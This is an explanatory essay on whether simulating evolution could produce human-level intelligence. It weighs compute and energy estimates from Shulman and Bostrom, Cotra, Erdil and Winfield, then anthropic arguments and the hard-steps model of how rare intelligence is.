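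A 2026 review, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, accepts that diet and ecology are key drivers of primate brain size but argues that they can't explain human cognition alone. Brains grew within species as well as between them, which the review takes as a sign of several pressures. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, also from 2026, finds that when primates change in size, the body tends to change first and the brain follows. It connects the later brain growth with social skills, but the order of change fits González-Forero's finding that a large-bodied ancestor helped.

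Genetics explains more about how the human brain grew than why. *Brain and Immune System Part II*, a 2025 review, describes ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans that arose when part of an older gene was copied about five million years ago. A mutation about two million years ago may have caused the gene to make the cells that produce cortical neurons divide more. Such a mutation would spread only if the benefit of the extra neurons outweighed the energy needed to sustain them.

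*Evolving a Field* (2026) objects that most explanations of human brain size are after-the-fact stories. It describes an alternative from Susan Antón and Christopher Kuzawa, in which bodies adjust to new conditions as they grow, and these adjustments guide later evolution. Similarly, in González-Forero's model, an *Australopithecus*-like population placed in the conditions set for modern humans develops brains almost as large as those of *Homo habilis* before any genes change. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles think immediate changes that large are probably unrealistic.

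### What the accounts have in common

All three accounts start from an animal that already had a good brain. Our ancestors inherited densely packed neurons, and primate brains had been getting larger long before humans appeared. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) cites earlier work which found that the increase in human brain size was exceptional in absolute terms, but its rate relative to body size was not.

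In these accounts, human intelligence also required a slow life and a reliable surplus of food. Chambers and colleagues link large brains to slow development, low fertility and long lives, which give learning time to become useful. In the González-Forero models, mothers feed their young while the young learn. A rich diet supports this learning, as does living in a group, which provides teachers and partners.

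Hands make intelligence more useful because an animal that works out how to crack a nut with a stone benefits only if it can hold the stone. Others can also copy what it does with its hands. Long lives and social living may help intelligence evolve without being necessary, since octopuses are clever despite having short and mostly solitary lives.

### What a designer could write down

Most of these conditions are easy enough to program. The difficulty is knowing which ones mattered and choosing the numbers.

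| Condition | How to program it | Evidence that it mattered in human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Costly brains | Charge energy for each neuron | Direct measurements of the cost |
| Food that takes skill to obtain | Hide it, or make it need processing | Correlations across primates, and the González-Forero models |
| Partners who may cheat | Repeated games with memory | Correlations with group size, and McNally's networks |
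| Learning from others | Copying with a set accuracy | Correlations with social learning, and Muthukrishna's simulation |
| Long, protected childhood | Let parents feed their young | Correlations across species, and a requirement of several models |
| Hands | Simulated bodies that can grip and carry | Inference, mainly from our own lineage |

Except on how much energy brain tissue uses, the evidence in the last column consists of correlations, inferences and models whose builders chose what to include. Group size, diet and population density are the least useful guides for a designer, because they are only proxies for the problems the animals had to solve. A simulation could have groups of 50 without giving its inhabitants any reason to remember one another.

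More specific quantities matter in the models, above all the accuracy of copying and how long extra skill keeps bringing benefits. But González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of little data on how much early humans gained from learning, and McElreath notes that measurements of how skill grows with age are scarce even for living people. A designer would therefore have to try many values and see which ones produced anything intelligent.

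## How much computation a rerun of evolution would take

A designer who has to try many settings will have to run evolution many times, so the computation needed for a single run matters. Two of the best-known estimates are near 10^34 and 10^41, but most of the difference comes from units. A total counts every operation (single arithmetic step) in a whole run, while a rate counts operations per second. A computer that does 10^16 operations per second does about 3 × 10^23 in a year, so confusing the rate with the total for a year-long run gives an error of more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

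### Counting insects

Shulman and Bostrom start with the number of neurons alive at any one time. The world has about 10^19 insects. Most may have only a few thousand neurons each, but to avoid underestimating, they give every insect as many as a fruit fly, 10^5. That makes 10^24 insect neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25. People hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

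They then suppose that a computer simulates a billion years of evolution in one year, which means running a billion times faster than life:

rate = 10^25 neurons × operations per neuron per simulated second × 10^9

The middle term depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
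| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the electrical currents through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Model that also divides the cell into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one should be 10^34, a thousand times higher. This error affects their conclusion that even a century of progress in computing would not be enough. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer did 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude and reach 10^31, which is just enough for the published lower figure, so their conclusion holds only with the corrected one.

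At the corrected low end, a one-year run takes about 3 × 10^41 operations. If avoiding nature's inefficiencies saved 25 orders of magnitude, the largest saving they mention, the run would take about 3 × 10^16 operations, which the 2012 supercomputer could have done in three seconds. This result falls within the range of their guesses, though nobody expects it.

More computers wouldn't be enough to meet the one-year deadline, because generations have to follow one another. Extra machines let a program simulate more animals at once, but they don't shorten the time it takes to simulate one animal's life. At a billion times the speed of life, a simulated second lasts a nanosecond, and a fast processor completes only a few steps in that time. Real neurons change within milliseconds, so simulating a second of their activity takes far more steps in sequence. A rerun would need a much longer deadline,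 or tests much shorter than a life.

### Counting worms

In the 2020 forecast that Lin criticised, Cotra treated evolution's total as one of several guesses at the computation needed, and gave it a weight of only 10 per cent. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation, which comes to

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

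The animals are nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Cotra chose them to represent the average ancestor because very small animals have always been numerous. The estimate of 10^4 operations per second is a little more than one for each of the worm's roughly 7,000 connections. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 operations per second each, together perform nearly as many as all the nematodes, but people have existed for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history.

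The two estimates are close once they are in the same units.

| | Insects, with the most abstract neurons | Worms |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Operations per neuron per second | 1 | 33 |
| All brains together, per second | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Length of evolution in seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Total operations | 3 × 10^41 | 10^41 |
| Rate needed to finish in a year | 10^34 | 3 × 10^33 |

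Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate agrees with Cotra's partly by luck. They count about 30 times as many neurons as Cotra does, but their least demanding neuron model needs about a thirtieth as many operations per neuron, so the differences roughly cancel. With their most detailed neuron model, the total would be about 4 × 10^51 operations, tens of billions of times Cotra's figure.

The uncertainty is mostly about neurons rather than the number of animals, because nobody knows how much of what happens inside a neuron matters for thinking. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that published estimates for a single human brain range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

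### Ceilings from sunlight

The Earth's energy supply also limits the total amount of computation. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation of this limit by the researcher Ege Erdil, who starts from 4 × 10^24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, a rule of physics, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which is 3 × 10^-23 joules at 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space. The Earth's energy could therefore power about 10^47 erasures a year.

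Erdil then lowers this figure for four reasons:

- one arithmetic operation takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (2 to 3 orders of magnitude)
- real physical systems use far more energy than the minimum (4 to 5)
- most of the energy does nothing for evolution (2 to 3)
- the Earth's surface is about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3 (2)

This leaves roughly 10^36 operations a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

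Ahuja and Schmidt use the efficiency of a person instead of the theoretical minimum. The average joule of sunlight surely did less computing than the average joule in a human being, since much of the sunlight only warmed the air or was reflected into space. This gives a ceiling of 6 × 10^40 operations based on the brain's energy use, or 2 × 10^40 based on the whole body's, both a little below Cotra's total. Their best guesses are between 10^37 and 10^38.

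These ceilings are hard to reproduce. A brain that does 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts does 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. At Erdil's rate, a billion years of energy is 4 × 10^33 joules, which would allow 2 × 10^47 operations, about three million times the higher ceiling. Ahuja and Schmidt must have counted only a small part of the energy or assumed the brain does far fewer operations per joule, and they don't explain which. Their result therefore only weakly supports Cotra's figure.

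Even a valid upper limit of this kind would apply only to the computation that living things performed. A computer uses far more energy to calculate how a leaf will fall than the leaf uses in falling. Ahuja and Schmidt accept that simulating the Earth could take more energy than the Earth ever received.

### Winfield's energy bill

Winfield instead starts from the electricity that artificial evolution already uses. In a typical experiment, a program evolves a controller of perhaps 100 artificial neurons for a simple robot. It tests 100 robots in each of 1,000 generations, which takes a workstation about ten hours and 9,000 kilojoules. Based on the number of connections, Winfield supposes that evolving a human-like brain would take at least 10^10 times as much energy, or about 0.1 exajoules (10^17 joules).

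In the Robohub article, Winfield treats this as the energy needed to simulate and test one human-scale creature. Multiplying it by a million, to allow for population, generations, other species and failed runs, gives 100,000 exajoules. The world used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so the total is roughly 200 years of energy use at that rate.

But the 9,000 kilojoules already covered a whole run of 100,000 tests, so a single test took about 90 joules. Scaling that up by 10^10 and multiplying by a million gives 0.9 exajoules, or about 15 hours of the world's energy use in 2010.

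The factor of a million is also much too small. If our ancestors numbered about 10,000 in each of the last 80,000 generations, natural selection tested 800 million of them. Testing that many would take 720 exajoules, or about 16 months of world energy use, even with no other species and no failed runs. One of Winfield's errors raises his estimate and the other lowers it, so the 200 years could be far too high or far too low.

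Winfield also estimates how much energy natural evolution used, which depends almost entirely on which organisms are counted. The upper bound is all the energy photosynthesis has captured since it began, about 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules. The lower bound follows our direct ancestors through seven stages. For each stage, Winfield multiplies the energy an animal used before it reproduced by the number of generations and the population size. The total given is about 8,000 exajoules, but the figures for the stages are ten times too high. For the hominid stage, for example, 46.5 million kilojoules × 400,000 generations × 1,000 individuals is 18.6 exajoules, not 186. The corrected lower bound is about 800 exajoules, and the upper bound is about seven billion times larger.

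Winfield's conclusion that the energy would be prohibitive easily holds for a total as large as Cotra's. AI chips of the early 2020s did very roughly 10^12 operations per joule. At that efficiency, Cotra's 10^41 operations would take 10^29 joules, which is 25,000 times the yearly energy in Erdil's calculation.

### Simulating the surroundings

All the estimates based on neurons leave out the animals' environment. Sempere objects that nobody can calculate what a neuron does without knowing what the animal sees and touches, so a rerun would have to simulate the surroundings as well. The simulated board that a Go program needs takes almost no computation, but a simulated sea floor might take a great deal.

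Sempere suggests the video game Minecraft as a modest example of a simulated world, which needs about 5 × 10^11 operations per second. The other extreme is a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt used such examples to calculate the total computation for all of evolution. The table adds a case in which every worm has its own computer capable of running Minecraft.

| Surroundings | Calculation | Total operations |
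|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10^11 per second × 10^16 seconds | 5 × 10^27 |
| One model of the Earth's atmosphere | 4 × 10^13 per second × 10^16 seconds | 4 × 10^29 |
| A Minecraft computer for each worm | 5 × 10^11 per second × 10^21 worms × 10^16 seconds | 5 × 10^48 |
| Every atom | 10^10 people × 10^28 atoms × 10^6 for everything else × 10^16 seconds | 10^60 |

Simulating one Minecraft world or one atmosphere would add very little to 10^41. But a computer running Minecraft simulates the world for a single player, and an atmospheric model divides the air into blocks kilometres across, which contain nothing a worm could burrow into or eat.

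The estimate for simulating every atom comes from a blogger known as Meandering Moose, who assumed one operation per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt rightly think this is much too low. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance about 10^-15 seconds at a time, so the total would be at least 10^75 operations.

Cotra had considered part of the objection in the original forecast. A model that learns from text needs almost no simulated environment. When AI systems learn to play video games, running the game takes about as much computation as running the AI, and Cotra saw no reason why the computation for environments would have to grow faster than the computation for the agents in them. If agents need others to interact with, copies of the same model can fill that role.

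This answer is good for the way companies train AI systems now, but less convincing for a rerun of evolution that starts with worms, because a worm's brain does so little computing that even a crude world could easily need more. Suppose the surroundings got as much computing as all the brains, 10^25 operations per second. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 2 × 10^12 for every plot ten metres square, enough for four computers running Minecraft. But each plot holds some 200 million worms, so each worm's share is only 10^4 operations per second. Simulating the surroundings would be feasible if many animals could share the same detail, but could raise the total by many orders of magnitude if each animal needed its own.

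Sempere doesn't choose a figure, and no one else has a good basis for choosing one. Evolution took place in a world that already existed, so its history doesn't indicate how much of that world a programmer would have to simulate.

### Today's training runs

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says this count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, notes that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

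Cotra's total is 10^15 times as large. Her worms would get through 10^26 operations in ten seconds, out of a history lasting 10^16 seconds.

Cotra's upper limit assumed that engineers' methods would be at least as efficient as natural selection. Mathematical ability has turned out to require far less computation than that limit. Today's models still lack some human abilities, and supplying those may take far more than 10^26 operations, but the total could still be far below 10^41. Someone who had treated evolution's total as a forecast would have expected the recent proofs to be many decades away.

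Part of the gap exists because the models learned from human writing, and the training figure leaves out the computation people's brains did to produce it. About 10^11 people have ever lived. If each thought for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, at 10^15 operations per second, the total would be 10^35 operations. Adding all of it to the training figure would shrink the gap from 15 orders of magnitude to six. That adds too much, since hardly any of that thinking was ever written down, but adding none of it understates the computation behind the models.

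On the same assumptions, one human lifetime of thought takes 10^24 operations, so 10^26 operations would be enough for 100 lifetimes, or a population of ten for ten generations. Selection could achieve almost nothing with so few lifetimes, so the gap does not show that a genetic algorithm could produce a mind with 10^26 operations. The AI systems made much better use of the same amount of computation because gradient descent doesn't require simulating a whole life to get a single score.

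10^41 is also not a safe upper limit for a genetic algorithm. The figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment, and it would be far too low if success normally takes many planets' worth of trials. Lin's objection about search spaces also applies, however long the program runs. But a program that uses short tests and starts from a late stage of evolution might need much less. The success of gradient descent doesn't help decide between these possibilities.

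### What Cotra's forecast got wrong

Cotra's forecast put human-level AI around the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, finds that the comparison with evolution had little to do with the error. The highest and lowest of Cotra's guesses roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one, based on a human brain doing tasks that last hours or days, would barely have changed the result. (The article gives evolution's total as 10^45, which is Erdil's figure rather than Cotra's.)

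The forecast's main mistake was to underestimate how fast training methods would improve. Cotra expected researchers to get about 30 per cent more out of each operation every year, an estimate based mostly on one paper about programs that label images. The actual improvement was about 200 per cent a year. Cotra had said she had researched this part of the forecast least.

Effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, was forecast to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because the amount of computation alone grew 3.6-fold and better methods tripled what each operation achieved. Correcting the growth rates moves the likely date in a later version of Cotra's model from 2043 to 2030.

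This progress would help much less with rerunning evolution. Better ways of training language models don't reduce the number of operations needed to simulate a worm or the mud around it, so only growth in the amount of computation helps. At 3.6-fold a year, the amount of computation would take about 27 years to grow by 15 orders of magnitude. It cannot grow that fast for that long unless chips also become vastly more energy-efficient, because the energy would run out first.

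## Whether the evolution of intelligence was a rare accident

The estimates of computation so far assume that one run of evolution would be enough. If only one in a thousand planets like Earth ever produced intelligent animals, someone who repeated the process faithfully should expect to need about a thousand runs. Both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments rule this out with the premise that if evolution produced human intelligence, it was not hard for evolution to do so. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth supports this premise much less than it seems to.

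### Why our own existence is poor evidence

In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman imagines an engineer who looks at nature to judge how hard things are to evolve. Some animals have sonar and humans have intelligence, so the engineer concludes that neither was very hard to evolve. This is reasonable for sonar, because if it were very hard to evolve, few planets would have it and we would not expect to find it on ours. But intelligence must have evolved on a planet before anyone there can ask how it evolved. Every civilisation that evolves will therefore find that its own planet produced intelligence, whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000.

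This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises when only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. It also applies to everything that human intelligence depended on. If our ancestors needed complex cells or a nervous system, we were bound to find those in our past too, however unlikely they were to evolve.

### Ten people or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading approaches with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, each in their own room. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand. The rooms are numbered from 1, and nobody can see into another room. Everyone is told these rules, and you then learn that your own room is numbered 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

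Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 per cent are. So once you know you are in one of them, the probability of heads is

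0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101

The other approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you know your room, you should think tails a hundred times as likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, you should think heads and tails equally likely, because ten people are in those rooms whichever way the coin fell.

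| | Probability of heads before you know your room | Probability of heads once you know it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

One argument for SIA is that if God repeated the experiment many times and everyone bet on tails before seeing their number, about 99 per cent of them would win. Shulman also compares the experiment to a radio show that rings one number from the directory after heads and a hundred after tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. Opponents can reply that the analogy fails because you existed before the show chose whom to ring, but not before God created you.

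### The assumption that makes intelligence easy

SIA strongly favours easy evolution. Suppose you initially think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on most living planets and that it evolves on only one in 10^1000. The first possibility gives about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA makes it about 10^1000 times as likely. Biological evidence could hardly change this. Even if fossils and genes favoured hard evolution by a factor of a trillion trillion (10^24), easy evolution would still be about 10^976 times as likely.

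SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers see what we see, so it doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. Our planet took about 4.5 billion years to produce us. If intelligence usually arose within a few million years, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arose as late as ours. We also see no aliens. The explanation SIA favours is that something usually stops civilisations from spreading after they evolve, since this allows for many more observers like us than if intelligence were rare.

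Many people find this suspicious. Shulman and Bostrom call the grounds for the conclusion "almost a priori", meaning that someone could nearly reach it without evidence. SIA also has the odd consequence that if you give any probability above zero to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, you must be certain that it does. Defenders of SIA can accept this, and for them the premise that intelligence evolves easily is secure.

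SSA alone gives no such support. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of its members come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard. Their existence therefore doesn't change the odds that intelligence evolves easily, provided the universe is large enough for it to have evolved somewhere even if it was hard.

But SSA does let us learn from anything that observers needn't have found on their own planet. Suppose echolocation exists either on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them, and both seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first. Anyone who doubts SIA therefore has to look for features of this kind in Earth's history.

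### Clever animals on other branches

Humans could still have evolved if octopuses, crows and elephants had not become intelligent, so the intelligence of these animals is evidence of this kind. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They remember things, communicate by sight and use tools.

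Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

These are cases of convergent evolution, in which similar traits appear independently in separate lineages. They count against any theory that the descendants of a simple worm rarely come to use tools. Moravec gave them great weight, but Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious, partly because very different brains can produce similar behaviour. A chess program can beat people with methods that are hard to adapt to other tasks. An octopus's brain may likewise work in a way that selection could never have extended to human-level thinking.

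We also could not detect luck that all these animals shared. They all live on Earth and inherited neurons from the same worm-like ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages and look very different, yet they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Similarly, that ancestor's nervous system may have contained something obscure that was essential for later intelligence and extraordinarily unlikely to evolve.

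Crows and elephants may share a more recent piece of luck, since both evolved their present abilities after an asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs. If dinosaurs had been preventing cleverer animals from evolving, these two cases would be less independent than they seem. Octopuses are better evidence here because the impact probably affected sea life differently.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this may not be strong evidence that the step from crow-level intelligence is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many animals extinct and firmly occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user. Most civilisations might therefore be alone on their planets even if that step were easy.

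### Bird and mammal brains

Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 bear on whether birds and mammals inherited intelligent brains from a common ancestor. The mammalian neocortex is arranged in layers, whereas the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists of clumps of neurons. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025), this difference led neuroanatomists a century ago to think that much of birds' behaviour was reflexive. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the circuits in both and found them surprisingly similar, which suggested that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later argued from how embryos develop that the similar circuits grow from different parts of the brain in birds and mammals.

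*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compared how sensory circuits develop in the pallium of chicks, mice and geckos. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain, and in mammals it includes the neocortex. The circuits do similar jobs, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions, and the excitatory neurons follow different genetic programmes from an early stage. This supports Puelles's view and suggests that birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately.

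Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, made an atlas of cell types in the chicken pallium and compared it with those of mammals and reptiles. Ikerbasque, the Basque science foundation, reports in a summary that birds have kept most of the inhibitory neurons (which quieten other cells) found in other vertebrates, but that most of the excitatory neurons (which pass information on) evolved in their own way in birds.

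So the circuits that birds and mammals use to process what they see and hear probably didn't depend on one lucky design. This partly answers the worry about shared ancestry, but only for circuits that evolved after the common ancestor, from which both lines inherited neurons and a basic forebrain. The studies also looked at chickens rather than crows, and at how brains are built, without measuring how well they reason.

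Shulman is left with three possibilities, which evidence from convergent evolution can't distinguish. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm with a simple nervous system, that nervous system may itself have been a rare piece of luck, or a rare step may separate humans from animals such as crows.

### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the date of our arrival is evidence that intelligence is rare. He compared three lengths of time. The first is the time evolution took to produce us, about 4 billion years. The second is the total time the Earth can support life before the ageing Sun makes it too hot, about 5.5 billion years on current estimates. The third, which is unknown, is the average time intelligence would take to evolve if planets stayed habitable for ever.

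That average could be anything from millions of years to trillions or far more. If it were much less than 5.5 billion years, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star, so an average of about 5.5 billion years would be a coincidence. The remaining possibility is that the average is much longer, in which case most Earth-like planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and only a few produce it in time.

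This argument depends on assuming at the outset that the average waiting time could fall anywhere in a huge range. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues made a similar assumption in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), and added the dates of earlier transitions, such as the origins of complex cells and sex. They concluded that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, though the dates alone aren't enough to determine how many.

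An example from the economist Robin Hanson, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, shows why. Someone has to open five locks in a row by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Everyone who tries has only one hour, and you hear only about those who succeed. In one successful attempt, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the other three look alike. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in successful attempts, because anyone who spent much longer on it ran out of time.

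### Counting the hard steps

A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the period in which a planet is habitable. Suppose intelligence requires n of them in a fixed order, and step i has a small constant chance λ_i of happening in any year once the previous step is complete. The chance that a single hard step happens within t years is about λt. For two steps, the chance that both events occur is about λ_1λ_2t², but they occur in the right order only half the time. With n steps there are n! possible orders, so

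chance of finishing by time t ≈ λ_1 λ_2 … λ_n × tⁿ / n!

If the planet is habitable for T years, the chance of finishing by T has the same form, with T in place of t. Dividing one by the other gives the chance that a planet which succeeds has done so by time t:

(t/T)ⁿ

The λs cancel, so the result doesn't depend on how hard the steps are, as with the locks. The formula also gives the chance that n points placed at random on a line of length T all fall within the first t. On planets that succeed, the dates of the hard steps are distributed like these points.

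If t is 4.4 billion years and T is 5.5 billion for Earth, the chance of completing seven hard steps this early is 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, estimate that land plants could survive for up to 1.86 billion more years, which would mean we arrived even earlier in Earth's habitable period.

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing this early, with 1.1 billion years left | The same, with 1.86 billion years left |
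|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 41% | 24% |
| 7 | 21% | 8% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% |

Our past therefore probably did not contain dozens of hard steps. The number can be roughly estimated as the time already used divided by the time left, because the last of n steps comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through the available time. With 1.1 billion years left, this gives four steps. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, used a slightly shorter future and preferred five or six. Graham and colleagues' longest estimate of the time left gives about 2.4. They add that fewer steps needn't make intelligence common, because even a single step could be arbitrarily unlikely.

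The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps happened recently. Suppose there were five, and human intelligence was the last. The other four should be scattered over the previous 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5 per cent. For the 60 million years or so since the first primates, it is about 5 per cent. If human intelligence required any hard steps during that time, it probably required only one.

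But some kinds of luck can't be detected from the dates. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that a nervous system evolves quickly on every planet and then keeps any rival design from evolving. If only one design in a million can be extended to human-level intelligence, such intelligence evolves on very few planets, but on those planets the steps happen at the same times as they would if every design could be extended. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes a related effect, in which a hard step competes with a faster change that leads to a dead end. Evolution soon gets stuck on planets where the hard step doesn't happen first, so on the successful planets it happened early. Hard steps could then be closer together and more numerous than the simple model allows.

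### The case against hard steps

In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question whether there were any hard steps. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. People think these were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

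Mills and colleagues also suggest that something may seem to have happened only once because earlier or parallel cases died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The ancestor of plants and their close relatives acquired its photosynthetic organelles by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know that organelles of this kind had been acquired twice.

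The first time an evolutionary step happens can also prevent it from happening again. Early photosynthesising bacteria may have outcompeted any newcomers before the newcomers' chemistry worked well. Life may also have made its own origin impossible to repeat, because it added oxygen to the air, which would destroy the chemical conditions in which life began.

That leaves Carter's question of why we arrived so late. Mills and colleagues answer that the Earth couldn't support humans until late in its history. The air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of that history. Judging by the highest settlements where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Oxygen settled near its present level 400 to 420 million years ago, so humans could have lived here for only the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history.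 On this view, evolution produced intelligence fairly soon after it became possible.

This greatly weakens Carter's argument, but it doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. If the available time began 0.4 billion years ago and will last another 1.1 billion years, a single hard step completed within that period would have about a 27 per cent chance (0.4 / 1.5) of happening this early. The timing is therefore no longer evidence for such a step, but it doesn't rule one out. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

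Carter suggested in 2007 that oxygen rose because of a hard step, the evolution of sexual reproduction. On his account, this led to more varied life, which buried more carbon and so left more oxygen in the air. Mills and colleagues cite models in which oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved. They accept that if the rise wasn't inevitable, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. Telescopes may help to settle this, because if many Earth-like planets of the right age have oxygen-rich air, neither photosynthesis nor the rise of oxygen can be very rare.

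### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson concedes that any particular step might have had to wait for the right environment, since nobody knows enough to rule that out, but argues that their account leaves several facts unexplained. The great changes in the history of life are spaced roughly evenly, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time the Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts both. Without hard steps, Hanson thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence for the gaps to match the time remaining.

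The spacing is weaker evidence than this suggests. The model predicts equal gaps only on average, and points placed at random on a line usually form clusters. With five steps, a typical gap should differ from the average by about 85 per cent of the average. The gaps between the five popular candidates average 0.84 billion years and vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion, so they are more regular than the model predicts. This may be partly because people drew up the list in hindsight and tended to choose one major change from each long stretch of history.

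Hanson also points out that the universe looks empty. If intelligence evolved on most planets like ours, some civilisation should have spread far enough for us to see it, and Hanson estimates that such civilisations arise only about once per million galaxies. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, a 2025 article, also treats the absence of visible aliens as support for the hard steps model, because rare intelligence is the simplest explanation for it. Mills and colleagues could say that searches have covered very little of the sky, or that civilisations seldom spread. Hanson objects that the second answer only moves the improbable step into our future. But an improbable step that comes after intelligence would not make it harder for a simulation to evolve intelligence.

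### Which luck a programmer would need

If the evolution of intelligence required luck, a faithful simulation of it would have to be rerun until the same luck occurred. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand, Cotra's estimate of 10^41 operations for a single run rises to about 10^44 for the expected number of runs. If it evolves on only one in 10^1000, no computer could ever complete enough runs.

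However, much of the luck may have involved things that a programmer can supply. The programmer doesn't have to wait for a stable climate or for oxygen to build up, and starting the simulation late, as Hannun favours, would skip any hard steps that came before the first nervous systems. But the programmer might unknowingly leave out whatever was special about those early nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well, but could still have subtle faults that matter.

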